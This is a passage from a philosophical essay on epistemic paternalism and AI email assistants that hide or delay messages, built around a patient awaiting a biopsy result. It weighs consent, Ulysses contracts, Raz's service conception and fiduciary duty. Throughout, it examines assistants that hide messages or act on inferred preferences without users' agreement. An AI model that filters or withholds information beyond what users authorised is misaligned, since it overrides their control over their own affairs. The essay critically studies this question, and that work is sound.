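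If epistemic paternalism is justified because better beliefs improve people's lives, then it is ordinary paternalism that works through information, and it would be arbitrary to allow interference for the sake of knowledge but not for other things that make life go better. Bullock compares someone who drew this line to a "dental health" paternalist, who thinks the only good reason to interfere with anyone is to improve their teeth.

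Someone who values knowledge only for its effects on well-being has reason to keep people ignorant, or even deceive them, when ignorance improves their lives. Bullock gives several examples. Warning patients about a medicine's side effects can bring on those effects, and in some settings informed patients have had more anxiety and pain than uninformed ones. Sugar pills may relieve symptoms only if the patient thinks they are real medicine. An inflated opinion of oneself may protect against depression. American officials have exaggerated the dangers of drugs, and if the exaggerations had improved people's lives, someone with this view couldn't object that the public was misinformed.

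The other answer is that true belief or understanding is valuable in itself. Bullock imagines someone who secretly plays physics lectures to you while you sleep, so that you wake up knowing some quantum mechanics. You have no interest in the subject, and the knowledge doesn't affect your well-being. You would have good reason to be annoyed, perhaps even if you had wanted to learn physics. The knowledge seems too small a benefit to outweigh your *personal sovereignty*, your right to the final say on matters that mainly concern you.

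Personal sovereignty also creates a problem for requiring epistemic and non-epistemic reasons to align. There is always at least one non-epistemic reason against interfering with a competent adult without asking, so under this requirement, interfering for that person's own epistemic good is never justified. Bullock thinks defenders of epistemic paternalism should go back to weighing the gains against the losses, however awkward that is.

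Her argument means that the clinic has to choose how to defend holding Ana's notice. If it holds the notice because accurate beliefs will make Ana's life better, it has to weigh everything else that affects her life, including how she would feel on learning that the report had been ready for hours. If it values accuracy for its own sake, it has to explain why preventing an afternoon's misunderstanding matters more than Ana's say over her own test result. The argument doesn't show that doctors may lie to patients, since a doctor can still object to lying because it destroys trust or because patients have a right to the truth.

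### Interference that makes people more autonomous

In *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, Croce (2020) argues that epistemic value can sometimes outweigh personal sovereignty. Following Feinberg, he treats autonomy as both a right to be left alone and a condition that people can have to different degrees, which depends on good judgement and other intellectual virtues. An interference that overrides someone's sovereignty could therefore make them more autonomous.

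In Croce's main example, Sarah grew up in a village where everyone believes the CIA was behind events such as 9/11. She moves to the city and asks her new friend Mary not to discuss the government. Mary finds out why, invites her to dinner, and shows her evidence against the theories along with articles about how isolated communities come to believe such things. Croce thinks Mary is justified even if Sarah ends up unhappier, estranged from her family and unsure whom to trust, because Sarah is in a better position to decide how to live.

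Many people will share that intuition, but Mary gives Sarah information and lets her do what she likes with it. Sarah can leave the dinner or refuse to read the articles. An assistant that hides a message doesn't give its recipient anything to accept or reject. Croce's argument also seems to rest more on autonomy than on knowledge, since he agrees that the secret physics lectures are wrong and says this is because they don't make the sleeper more autonomous. If so, he has found another good, autonomy, that can outweigh sovereignty, but hasn't shown that knowledge alone can outweigh it.

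Croce's best example in favour of filtering involves Jerry, who is helping to shortlist forty applicants for twenty jobs and has become biased against women without realising it. His colleague Kate removes the personal details from the CVs before giving them to him, and he probably judges the applicants better without them. But Croce acknowledges that Kate could justify this by the applicants' right to a fair assessment, whether or not it helps Jerry. As in the jury case, the most convincing reason for withholding information is that somebody else would suffer from the mistake.

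Jerry's case also makes it harder to say who is competent to direct their own inquiries. Bullock limits her dilemma to competent people and says that interference may be acceptable in children's education. Jerry is an adult, but he can't correct a bias he doesn't know he has. Croce describes a gifted mathematics student whose professor gives him a famous problem without saying that someone has already solved it, because he will learn more by trying. The student can't yet tell which way of learning would suit him better. If these adults aren't competent in the relevant sense, Bullock's dilemma doesn't apply to much of the interference with adults. Croce admits that he has no ready answer.

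On his account, the clinic's case is weak, because the delay leaves Ana knowing less for three hours without improving her judgement. Sending an explanation with the report might improve it.

### What the inquirer wants to know

A helper can also fail on purely epistemic grounds. In *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, Simpson (2022) accepts that courts may keep some evidence from juries. But he objects to using the courts as a model for the rest of life, because a helper who doesn't consult people is often bad at working out what would help them.

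Suppose you overhear a woman in a library say she wants to read about the Vietnam War. You know the subject and see that one book on the shelf is much less reliable than the others, so you hide it in your bag until she leaves. This may well save her from some false beliefs. But people's interests change as they read. She might have become curious about the battles her father fought in, or about war photography, and the bad book might have been a good place to start. If you had asked, you could have recommended the other books and warned her about that one.

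Simpson adds that people have limited attention to divide between learning new things and thinking through what they already know. He draws on work by the philosopher Jane Friedman to argue that there is no general rule for choosing between them at a given moment. A chess coach may know far more than her pupil about openings and endgames, but the pupil often knows better whether he can take in a new opening today or should replay some old games. So a good coach offers her expertise and lets him help direct the lesson.

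Defenders of epistemic paternalism often appeal to education. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests that pupils might end up with truer beliefs if a teacher simply told them that all drugs are bad, because an accurate account of the risks might confuse them. Simpson wonders how many people have come away from such lessons with false beliefs about the relative dangers of marijuana, alcohol and prescription painkillers. This is an empirical question, and he doesn't claim to know the data. But the example shows how easily a simplification meant to prevent one mistake can cause another.

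Ana may mainly want to know whether to cancel a trip on Saturday, or she may want an hour with the report to think of questions before the doctor rings. The clinic may assume that her only question is whether she has cancer. Nobody can infer her priorities from the pathology. An assistant that has read years of her email might guess them, but when it knows that a biopsy is coming, it could ask her how she wants to hear the result.

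Simpson recognises that nobody can consult every social media user before dealing with misinformation. He suggests learning more about what people who believe conspiracy theories are looking for, though he admits this may be too optimistic. Ana's clinic can't claim that consulting her is impractical, since it already has to talk to her to take the biopsy.

### Interventions on social media

The strongest case for interfering without asking may therefore be online, where asking is difficult and false beliefs can harm people who don't hold them. *Epistemic Paternalism Online* (Castro, Pham and Rubel, 2020) defends Facebook's decision to use Click-Gap to move likely fake news down users' feeds. The paper asks whether anyone affected by a change could reasonably reject how it treats them, considering whether it harms or respects people and how good the reasons for it are.

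Castro and colleagues compare two earlier decisions by Facebook. In 2018, the company stopped outside apps from reading users' events because this had exposed private information about people without their agreement. Users could no longer add events to their calendars automatically, but nobody could reasonably object to a small inconvenience that protected others' privacy. In 2012, Facebook secretly filtered cheerful posts from some users' feeds and gloomy posts from others' for a week to see whether their moods would change. The experiment included 689,003 people. Castro and colleagues think it was wrong mainly because it used people without giving them a chance to consent. Facebook had little reason for it beyond curiosity, and with around a billion users it could easily have found volunteers.

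They think Click-Gap resembles the privacy change. Users can still post what they like and follow whom they like. Most people want their beliefs to be accurate, so shielding them from stories that pretend to be news helps them believe what they would endorse on reflection. The policy may also protect third parties, for instance if fewer parents refuse to vaccinate their children. Publishers of fake news lose some audience, but they are still free to argue for their views honestly.

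This is a reasonable defence of a mild policy, but it relies on evidence about a stronger one. Castro and colleagues cite a finding that sharing of fake news on Facebook fell by about 75% after the company banned advertisements containing it. Banning advertisements is quite different from moving posts down a feed, so the figure is weak evidence of how well Click-Gap works. They also assume that the company mostly demotes the right things.

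Their test leads to a different answer in Ana's case. As with her aunt's email, no third party gains when the clinic holds back her result, and the clinic could easily ask her. In those respects, holding it back is closer to the 2012 experiment than to Click-Gap. Castro and colleagues' principle about consent doesn't quite cover this case, because they apply it to *using* people. A clinic that delays a notice for Ana's sake affects her without using her, so the objection has to be based on her autonomy instead.

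### Releasing medical results

Doctors have long claimed a *therapeutic exception*, which allows them to withhold information that would itself harm the patient. The UK Supreme Court considered its limits in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would become stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her about the risk because she thought women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean, which she believed wasn't in their interests. The baby's shoulders did become stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

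The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. Doctors may still withhold information if they reasonably believe that disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health. But the judges added that a doctor can't use this exception to stop a patient from making a choice the doctor thinks is bad for her.

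*Montgomery* concerns the risks of treatment rather than the timing of test results, so it doesn't settle when Ana's clinic must release her report, but its distinction between harm caused by information and a patient's choices is still useful. A doctor who believes that a suicidal patient may harm himself after reading a diagnosis could fit the exception, because the worry is about the effect of the information. The exception doesn't cover a doctor who fears that Ana will look up her condition and ask for a different operation, since that worry is about her decision. Nor does it cover a few hours of distress, which fall well short of serious detriment to health.

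In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Congress prohibited "information blocking", meaning practices that interfere with access to electronic health information. After the federal rules began to apply in April 2021, many hospitals stopped routinely delaying test results in their online portals. The rules included an exception for preventing harm, but to withhold a patient's own results from her, a clinician had to have reason to expect danger to someone's life or physical safety, so the prospect of distress wasn't enough. A clinic could still delay results if the patient had asked it to.

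Some states require delays instead. In 2025, Texas legislators passed a law requiring a delay of about three days before patients could see certain sensitive results electronically, including pathology reports likely to show cancer. Kentucky had already adopted a 72-hour delay. These laws can coexist with the federal rules because a legally required delay doesn't count as information blocking. They give doctors time to call first, but they also keep patients waiting much longer than a delay of a few hours would.

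The best-known survey of what patients want is *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results Through an Online Patient Portal* (Steitz, Turer and colleagues, 2023). It collected replies from 8,139 patients at four American academic medical centres who had looked at test results online. About 96% preferred to get results immediately, even if no clinician had reviewed them yet, as did 95% of those with abnormal results. Seeing the result before hearing from a clinician made 16.5% of patients with abnormal results more worried, compared with 5% of those with normal ones.

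The survey shows that patients can be worried by a result and still want it immediately. Among patients with abnormal results, 16.5% became more worried and about 5% did not want immediate release. Even if everyone in the second group also became more worried, at least a tenth or so of the patients with abnormal results were more worried and still wanted the results straight away.

Fewer than one in five of the patients contacted for the survey replied, and all who did already used a portal and had chosen to look at their results, so the survey would have missed people who avoid portals out of dread. An abnormal result could also be a slightly high cholesterol level, so the figures may understate how strongly people react to a cancer diagnosis. But a clinic that delays every report would need to explain why its patients are so different from these. Immediate release by default also doesn't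 suit the 4% of patients who would rather wait, which is a lot of people at a large hospital.

### Not wanting to know

Some patients don't want information about their health, or don't want it yet. The Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine (1997) entitles people to know what has been collected about their health, but also requires that their wishes not to know be observed.

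Philosophers disagree about whether autonomy supports a right not to know. If autonomy means having the final say over one's own affairs, Ana can choose not to know a result just as she can choose to read it. If it means being able to make well-informed choices, ignorance makes her less autonomous, even if she chose it. Croce's view tends to support telling people more than they asked for.

Bullock uses the case of Daphne, who takes a genetic test because her children may have as much as a one in four chance of Tay-Sachs disease. She then becomes pregnant and decides she no longer wants the result. She spends her pregnancy worrying, although her doctor knows that she doesn't carry the trait. Bullock thinks the benefits of telling her probably outweigh the harm of overriding her wishes. In a similar example from Croce, a doctor tells an anxious bone marrow donor that his operation went well,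 although the donor had asked not to hear about its effects.

Both are good news, which makes disclosure look better than it would as a general practice. Suppose that Daphne's doctor always tells patients like her when they are in the clear and, as they asked, says nothing when they aren't. Once patients know this, anyone who hears nothing will conclude that the news is bad, so the doctor can no longer keep a promise of silence to the patients for whom it matters most. Breaking the promise once, in secret, might do Daphne a great deal of good, but a hospital or an AI assistant that follows a rule for thousands of people can't count on the rule staying secret.

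The right not to know also has limits when other people are at risk. If Ana's result showed an infection she could pass on, or a genetic condition her sister might share, someone else would have a stake in whether Ana learned about it.

An AI intermediary can violate a person's right not to know by volunteering information. Suppose Ana has decided to leave the clinic's message until the weekend, and her assistant puts "biopsy shows no cancer" at the top of her morning summary. It has told her something she had chosen not to find out yet. If it does this only for good results, she will infer bad news when a summary mentions a message from the clinic without giving the result. If the assistant always told her only that a result was available, she could choose when to read it. Withholding the result in this way isn't paternalistic, because Ana herself decided to wait.

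### Doubts about capacity

So far Ana has been a competent adult. Feinberg's soft paternalism allows people to override someone's choice if it isn't voluntary enough, or to step in briefly to find out whether it is. This might apply in cases of ignorance, crisis, childhood or impairment.

The simplest case is ignorance. If Ana doesn't know that an email is forged, the assistant may hold it only until it has warned her. In a crisis, she may be unable to think clearly for a while. If she has just learned that her aunt has died, an assistant might hold a hostile email from a former friend until the next day, because she may send a reply she will regret. It shouldn't delay a message about the funeral.

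Children are less able than adults to judge what is good for them, although a sixteen-year-old is much more able than a six-year-old. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in 2024, prohibits social media platforms from sending under-18s notifications about algorithmic feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees. The ban was due to take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalised the rules. It is fairly easy to defend as soft paternalism, because a feed can wait until morning, private messages from friends are exempt, and the child can still open the feed without the prompt. An app that hid a teenager's messages about sex or religion would need a much better justification, since those messages may concern decisions the teenager is already beginning to make.

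Impairment is the hardest of the four because it varies. A man with early dementia may be unable to manage his investments but still able to decide whether he wants to know a diagnosis. He may also think more clearly in the morning than in the evening. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires people to presume that an adult has capacity, and to take all practicable steps to help him decide before treating him as unable to. It also forbids inferring incapacity merely from an unwise decision.

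These are good rules for a filter as well. If his daughter isn't sure whether he would understand a letter from the hospital, asking him about it is often the quickest way to find out. If he can say what the letter is about and what he wants to do, her doubt was mistaken, and nobody has hidden anything from him. If he can't, his answer may still show what he cares about, such as wanting her to be there when he hears the news. An assistant that withholds the letter before asking him gives him no chance to show that he could have coped.

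*Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what such protection is like for the people who receive it. The researchers studied 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment who had used AI systems for purposes such as health advice, memory training and company. They interviewed 31 of them directly and spoke to a doctor or relative about the other 14.

People with mild impairment often resented the safeguards. One man tried to change the time of a reminder, but the app required a second person's face to confirm it. Another participant complained that a system kept telling him to consult his family about things he could decide himself, saying he was an adult and should have his own dignity. Someone else wanted a general idea of what a symptom meant and was always told to see a doctor. Some health apps sent abnormal readings directly to caregivers rather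 than showing them only to the user, which is very close to what Ana's clinic might do with her result.

Others valued the same restrictions. One participant trusted a system more because it wouldn't directly identify the cause of his dizziness. A man with moderate impairment said limited information would once have made him angry but now suited him, because he could feel his mind slowing down.

Complaints became rare as impairment became more severe, but Meng and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign that strong protection works well for such users. People with severe impairment may have adapted, may have caregivers who have taken over the difficult parts, or may no longer be able to recognise a restriction and object to it. All 31 people who spoke for themselves had mild or moderate impairment, so the study contains no direct testimony from anyone with severe impairment. One caregiver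 said that a woman simply does as she is told and shows no sign of minding, but her behaviour tells us little about what she wants.

Since the researchers recruited participants through clinics and interviewed them once, the study can't show how common these reactions are, or how one person's views change as an illness progresses. But it does give a reason to ask early, while someone with mild dementia can still say which messages his daughter may read first and which news he would want to hear from her. If the family waits until he stops objecting, they will have to guess what he would have wanted.

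### Whose preferences the protector follows

People who protect others in this way usually mean well, but they may be mistaken about whose preferences they are serving. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021) reports an experiment on this, in which participants called choice architects decided which options other people would have. The options were sums of money paid at different times, so those people could take less money sooner or wait for more.

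Choice architects often removed the impatient options, even though they could have given advice instead, and they believed that the choosers would benefit. Ambuehl and colleagues found that they acted as if they wanted other people's choices to match their own ideals. A wish to protect others from a temptation they knew in themselves does not seem to explain this, because the people who removed impatient options were not particularly those who wished they could resist such options in their own lives. Choice architects even removed impatient options when all the payments were some way off, so that nobody was tempted by immediate cash. Their decisions in the laboratory also predicted whether they supported real paternalistic policies.

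Choosing between payments is very different from reading a pathology report, and the experiment didn't test doctors, relatives or software companies. But it suggests how a careful person could set up a bad filter. A doctor who would want to hear about cancer from a person might set the clinic's system to hold results until someone has called the patient, and sincerely believe that patients want this. A colleague who would rather read the report alone might release everything immediately, with the same confidence. Unlike the choice architects, doctors have experience of how patients react to bad news. But much of that experience is with patients who heard the news from a doctor, so it doesn't show how those patients would have felt about reading it first.

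## Consent and delegation

A clinic can avoid guessing what Ana wants by asking her. If she tells it to hold her result until the doctor has called, holding the result carries out her own decision. This isn't paternalistic on Dworkin's definition, because she has consented. Many people who use an email assistant are in the same position, since they wanted it to give them less to read. Consent is the best defence of filtering because it doesn't rely on anyone else's view of what is good for the recipient.

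For a single message, the argument goes like this:

1. Ana agreed that the assistant could hold messages back.
2. She understood what it would hold back.
3. Her agreement covers messages of this kind.
4. She can withdraw it.
5. So by holding this message back, the assistant serves her and doesn't overrule her.

If Ana asks the assistant to put newsletters in a folder, and it stops when she tells it to, all four premises are true and she has nothing to complain about, but most filtering doesn't fit the premises this clearly.

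### Testing the premises

People often "agree" to a filter by doing nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) discusses when silence counts as consent, which matters to philosophers because few citizens expressly agree to obey the state. If the chair of a board proposes a meeting date, asks for objections and hears none, the members have consented. A. John Simmons argues that silence counts as consent only if everyone understands it that way, it is clear how and when to consent, consenting isn't difficult, and the consequences of objecting aren't too bad. If Ana's phone arrives with sorting switched on and she has never heard of the setting, her silence isn't consent. Her silence would count for much more if the phone asked her on the first day and gave her an ordinary inbox when she said no.

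The person making the proposal also needs some standing to make it. Lea Brilmayer imagines a window washer who swings into the boardroom and proposes the same date. The members' silence wouldn't commit them to anything. Similarly, if a shop wrote to Ana that it would rearrange her inbox unless she objected by Friday, her silence wouldn't be consent. The email provider she chose has more standing to propose this than the shop does, but it still has to ask properly.

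It is hard for Ana to understand what she is agreeing to because she can't know in advance which messages the assistant will hold back. If she had to read them all first, she wouldn't need the assistant. She can only agree to a rule or to someone's discretion. A patient can agree to an operation without hearing about every cut, but should know the main risks. Similarly, Ana should know what kinds of message the assistant may hide, roughly how often it makes mistakes, and where the hidden messages go. If the company told her only that the assistant would bring up what matters, she didn't agree to let it hide news of an illness in the family.

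A user's agreement to filtering may not extend to every message her instruction covers. "Hide newsletters" literally includes the issue warning her that her payment has failed, but a human secretary would know to pass that one on. It seems sensible to let an assistant depart from her words in the same way. However, an assistant that acts on her purposes could also decide that she dislikes newsletters because they distract her, and then hide her friends' jokes. An extra newsletter takes her a few seconds to dismiss and she can see the mistake, but she may never find out about a hidden message. So an assistant should probably interpret her instructions narrowly when it hides things and generously when it shows them.

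Finally, being able to switch the setting off helps Ana only if she has some reason to do so, she does it in time, and the held messages still exist. If she withdraws her agreement on Friday, she won't get back the appointment that was free on Tuesday.

### From an instruction to a guess

The clinic's notice could end up hidden in four ways, and her authority for hiding it gets weaker from one to the next.

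Ana might give a *specific instruction*: "Hold anything from the clinic until the doctor has called." If the assistant does so, she can't fairly object, even if she later wishes she had read the report sooner. But she probably didn't mean the instruction to cover cases where the doctor is ill and never calls, or where the notice tells her to go to hospital tonight.

A user might delegate in general terms by telling an assistant, "Deal with my email and show me what matters." She has given the assistant some discretion, so she has to accept an occasional misfiled invoice. It is less clear that this discretion covers her medical news, because she was probably thinking of invoices when she gave the instruction. Many people seem to want to delegate only in part. *From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) asked 272 participants about 23 mundane scenarios, and they chose partial delegation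 most often. If people can choose only between "manage my inbox" and "don't", they may therefore delegate more than they want to.

Suppose an email app delays sensitive health messages until the evening by default, and Ana, a user, leaves the setting on. If the app explained the delay and she decided to keep it, her choice is nearly as good as an instruction. If the explanation was only in the terms of service, we know only that she wanted an email app. Accepting a default also doesn't mean accepting changes the company makes to it later.

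The weakest case is an *inferred preference*. Ana left the clinic's last three messages unopened for days, so the software predicts that she would rather not see the next one straight away. Behaviour can be misleading evidence of what people care about, but even if the prediction is right, Ana hasn't agreed to anything. A friend who correctly predicts that you would lend him your car has a good reason to ask for it, but he still shouldn't take it without asking. We accept a guess from a paramedic when the patient is unconscious and can't be asked, but an email assistant can nearly always ask the user.

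The assistant's guess about what Ana wants to see could be more accurate than an instruction she gave in a hurry. But if the assistant follows her instruction, any mistake is her own rather than one somebody else made for her. That difference matters a lot for a message about a biopsy, but hardly at all for shop advertisements, where a guess is good enough and asking about every one would be maddening.

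### What people say they accept

Could a deployer skip asking users for consent if it knew that most people approve of what its assistant does? *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (information systems) reports a field study with 305 participants and 23 everyday scenarios (Mihale-Wilson, 2025). It examined whether people recognise when AI assistants overstep, and how they respond to assistants that take more or less initiative. Participants broadly accepted milder interventions, which Mihale-Wilson calls soft paternalism. They consistently resisted fully autonomous action, although they didn't always see it as reducing their autonomy. Some may have simply feared mistakes, or felt that the assistant had gone too far without thinking of this as a loss of autonomy.

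The results are a good reason for assistants to check with people before acting alone, but a much weaker reason to switch on milder filtering without asking. People can approve of a kind of assistant without permitting a particular one to filter what they see. Suppose 280 of 305 people approved of an assistant that delays distressing messages. The other 25 would not have given consent, and neither would Ana, who wasn't in the study.

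People who judge a scenario have also been told what the assistant in it is doing, while Ana may not know what hers does. Psychologists use the word *reactance* for the resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* describes an online experiment in which 137 people shopped for a T-shirt under varying degrees of influence from a budget app. The paper warns that opaque AI may restrict people without their noticing, so that this natural defence fails. If that is right, a company can't infer much from how few users complain about its filter.

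### Monday's instruction and Sunday's request

After spending a weekend answering colleagues' emails, Ana tells her AI assistant to hide her work mail on Sundays. The following Sunday, she asks to see it. Telling the assistant to do what Ana wants doesn't settle which instruction it should follow, because she gave both.

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, described cases in which a person's preferences when she makes a decision differ from those she had beforehand. If she could have made a binding decision earlier, she would have chosen differently from how she knew she would choose when the time came. His examples include staying awake, stage fright and spending binges.

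Philosophers call an arrangement for such cases a *Ulysses contract*. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him when he begs for release. Pelc likes to ask graduate students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust (*Ulysses Unbound*, 2026). Ana's assistant has a similar problem.

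There is a good case for Monday's instruction. Ana knew what she is like on Sundays and predicted exactly this request, so the assistant learns nothing new from it. People usually have no reason to get rid of options, but as Jon Elster's *Ulysses Revisited* explains, they sometimes benefit from having fewer. If Ana can get her mail by asking, she has to spend the afternoon resisting the urge to ask. If the assistant refuses her, it is enforcing her own judgement, not that of her employer or a software company.

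But the Ana who lives through Sunday afternoon is a competent adult, and she may know something she didn't know on Monday, such as that a client is threatening to leave. *How should we treat our future selves?* argues that a person's future self has a "right to an open present", a claim to act on the principles she holds then, and that the present self is responsible for the predictable effects of her actions on the future one. On this view, Ana isn't entitled on Monday to decide Sunday entirely as she likes, even though the day is her own.

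*Binding the Self* (2023) proposes that a person has the authority to make a Ulysses contract only insofar as her earlier wishes express her current values better than her present wishes do. If Ana still cares most about a free afternoon with her friends and is asking for her mail because of a lull in the conversation, Monday's instruction should stand. If she has since taken on a project she loves and would happily give up a Sunday for it, Sunday's request should override that instruction.

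This seems right about which instruction has more authority, but it is hard for an assistant to apply. It would have to work out from a one-line request which of Ana's wishes reflects her values. If it could refuse her whenever it thought she wasn't being true to herself, she would lose much of the control that consent was meant to give her.

In a Ulysses contract, the helper holds the person to her plan and also ignores her attempts to cancel it. Instructions to an assistant often ask only for the first, as in "Hide my work mail on Sundays." Most people who said this would be astonished if the assistant refused to show them their mail when they asked for it on a Sunday, so the assistant should show it.

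If Ana had added "even if I ask", the assistant would have a reason to refuse her later request, and the strength of that reason would depend on the stakes. Ulysses would have died if the crew had untied him. Giving in would lose Ana an afternoon, while refusing might lose her the client. The assistant would have a much stronger reason to refuse a recovering gambler who had told it to hide betting offers however much he pleaded. Ana could also have chosen something between refusal and immediate compliance, such as a twenty-minute wait.

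### Raz's service conception

Perhaps a filter doesn't need Ana's instructions if it sorts her messages better than she could. The most influential account of when people should defer like this is Joseph Raz's. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to somebody else's. He calls his answer the *service conception*, because it says that an authority has to serve the people it directs. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

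- *Normal justification:* a person would act better on the reasons she already has by trying to follow the authority than by trying to follow those reasons directly.
- *Independence:* on this matter, it is better for her to act on the right reasons than to decide for herself.
- *Dependence:* the authority bases its directives on reasons that already apply to her.

Raz also thinks that an authority's directive replaces some of a person's own reasons rather than just adding to them. To see why this can make sense, suppose the assistant correctly sorts 90 out of 100 messages into those that need a reply today and those that don't, while Ana would get 70 right by skimming. If she overrules it whenever she disagrees, she ends up with her own sorting and gets 70 right. To benefit from the assistant, she has to accept its judgement in at least some of the cases where she disagrees with it.

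The other two conditions limit when Ana should do this. An assistant that ranks messages by how much advertisers pay fails the dependence condition, because those payments aren't among Ana's reasons. The independence condition protects decisions that are worth making for oneself. Raz thinks people partly create the value in their lives through their own projects and relationships. So even if the assistant could predict better than Ana which relatives deserve a prompt reply, she might reasonably want to decide that herself.

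Ana must also be able to know that the assistant meets the conditions. She could read everything for two weeks and compare her own choices with the assistant's, but she would learn a lot about how it handles invoices and very little about how it handles rare messages such as biopsy results. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) doubts that people can generally know this. One reason is that they may be unable to compare the value of getting things right with the value of deciding for themselves. Another is that the normal justification condition gives a person reason only to act *as if* an authority were legitimate, which she can do without believing it. This second problem is less serious for Ana, because to stop skimming her inbox she only has to act as if the assistant sorts it well.

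If the assistant meets every condition, Ana has good reason to rely on it, but nobody gains a right to make her do so. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) discusses Stephen Darwall's objection to Raz, which illustrates this distinction. Darwall imagines a financial expert who knows so much more about pensions than he does that he would do best just to follow her directions. She still has no right to order him to invest, and he has no duty to obey her.

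Raz agreed that the expert has no authority over Darwall's actions, but thought his own theory could explain why. Once she has told Darwall which fund to choose, Darwall knows as much about that choice as she does, so he no longer needs to treat her word as an order. This explanation wouldn't work for a filter that hides messages, because Ana never learns the information it acts on. But Darwall's intuition still applies. The expert's knowledge is a reason for him to hire her, but it wouldn't excuse her if she moved his savings without asking.

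Raz's defence of authority suggests the same limit. The anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff had argued that a rational person must always act on her own assessment of right and wrong. Raz replied that deferring to an authority can be a way of using one's own judgement, and compared it with taking advice or using a technical device. In this sense, Ana still relies on herself if she chose the filter because she judged it to be good, but not if a company secretly switched it on.

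Kirby argues that Raz isn't consistent about this. In other work, Raz says that a government can have authority over citizens who sincerely reject its principles, and that their consent adds little. That claim is about governments, which have to make common rules for people who disagree, so a company can't simply apply it to its users. Some philosophers argue that the state's power is justified without consent because it is necessary for morally urgent ends such as justice or a stable social order. Blocking a virus that would spread from Ana's account to thousands of others might just meet that standard, but hiding her aunt's email wouldn't.

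### A duty of loyalty

Even if Ana has checked the assistant carefully, next month the company behind it could find a more profitable way to sort her mail. Clients of lawyers, doctors and investment advisers face a similar risk, since they often can't tell good advice from bad. The law therefore makes these professionals *fiduciaries*, people who must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) argues that conversational AI agents should meet a similar standard, because companies design these agents to act like trusted advisers, and the agents learn intimate things about their users. The duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy the agents.

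A fiduciary agent would have to act in good faith for the user's benefit and keep the user's information private. It would also have to disclose conflicts of interest, and the company might have to remove a serious conflict or have the agent decline to answer. For example, if someone asks about small-business loans and payday lenders have funded the platform, the agent should mention the funding. An email assistant under the same duty couldn't push an airline's offers to the top of a user's inbox in return for a secret payment.

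A loyal agent could still be overbearing. Erickson considers an agent that refuses to give a user tips on the best vape because vaping is bad for him. Erickson argues that a fiduciary could refuse egregious requests, such as illegal or highly unethical ones, but still provide information that might harm the user, perhaps with a warning. Where to draw the line may depend on how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects other people. Erickson admits that this will take careful deliberation about particular contexts, but thinks the agent should be an adviser who respects the user's autonomy, not a moral authority.

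This is a sensible answer for an agent that responds to questions. The man who asks about vapes knows what he asked for and can look elsewhere if the agent refuses. But Ana never asked for her aunt's email, so she wouldn't know if the assistant withheld it.

Loyalty might even make things worse. Erickson wants fiduciary agents to consider users' health and well-being more broadly, and to behave differently towards users who show signs of distress. An engineer could easily turn that into a rule for hiding bad news when Ana is having a bad week. The assistant would have no conflict of interest to disclose, and its deployer might sincerely want the best for her.

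A fiduciary filter would therefore also need a duty to inform, as human fiduciaries do. The American Bar Association, in its guidance on professional conduct, tells lawyers to inform clients promptly of settlement offers, unless the client has already said that such an offer would be acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorised the lawyer to accept or reject it. A lawyer can't hide an offer just because she thinks the client would be foolish to take it. The exceptions depend on what the client has said, and an email assistant could likewise hold back bad news only if the user has said it may.

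### When an employer or parent is the deployer

It may be unclear whose interests the assistant should serve. If Ana's employer pays for it and chooses its settings, the company that makes it has to satisfy the employer, even though Ana is the one affected by what it hides. Google gives workplace administrators no control over AI Inbox, but another company could sell employers that control.

Employers have some say over what their staff attend to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a manager whose authority extends only to employees' duties at work. Her instructions can override an employee's opinion that another task would be more efficient, but perhaps not an objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. So Ana's employer may put customers' complaints at the top of her work inbox without asking her to approve each rule. That authority doesn't cover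 an email from a recruiter, an invitation to join a union or a notice that the clinic sent to her work address.

The employer might reply that Ana consented to all of this by keeping her job. David Hume answered a similar argument about citizens who stay in their country. He said that a man carried onto a ship against his will doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying on board if his only way to leave is to jump into a stormy sea. Hume's critics point out that people can be bound by agreements they made to avoid something terrible, such as a contract for health insurance. So a contract that Ana signed because she needed the money may well commit her to the firm's rules about work email. But she can't have agreed to the filter, because nobody mentioned it.

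An employer may sort Ana's work mail for the firm's benefit, but the law often treats parents as fiduciaries for their children, so a mother who sets up an assistant for her seven-year-old has to choose its settings for his sake. Normally the assistant can serve him by following her instructions. As he gets older, his agreement should count for more. When he is fourteen, she could tell him that the filter exists, even if she doesn't yet let him switch it off.

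Parents can have conflicts of interest too. After a bitter divorce, a mother might tell the assistant to hide the father's messages from their son, sincerely believing that they upset the boy. The boy might think his father had stopped writing. A company that wanted to be loyal to the child could let the mother filter out strangers and advertisers but refuse to hide the other parent's messages without a court order.

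## Filtering for people who supervise AI agents

An *overseer* is a person charged with checking what an AI system does and stopping it if needed. Much of that checking is for other people's sake, so the loss from filtering what an overseer sees usually falls on somebody else, whereas a boy who never receives his father's messages bears the loss himself.

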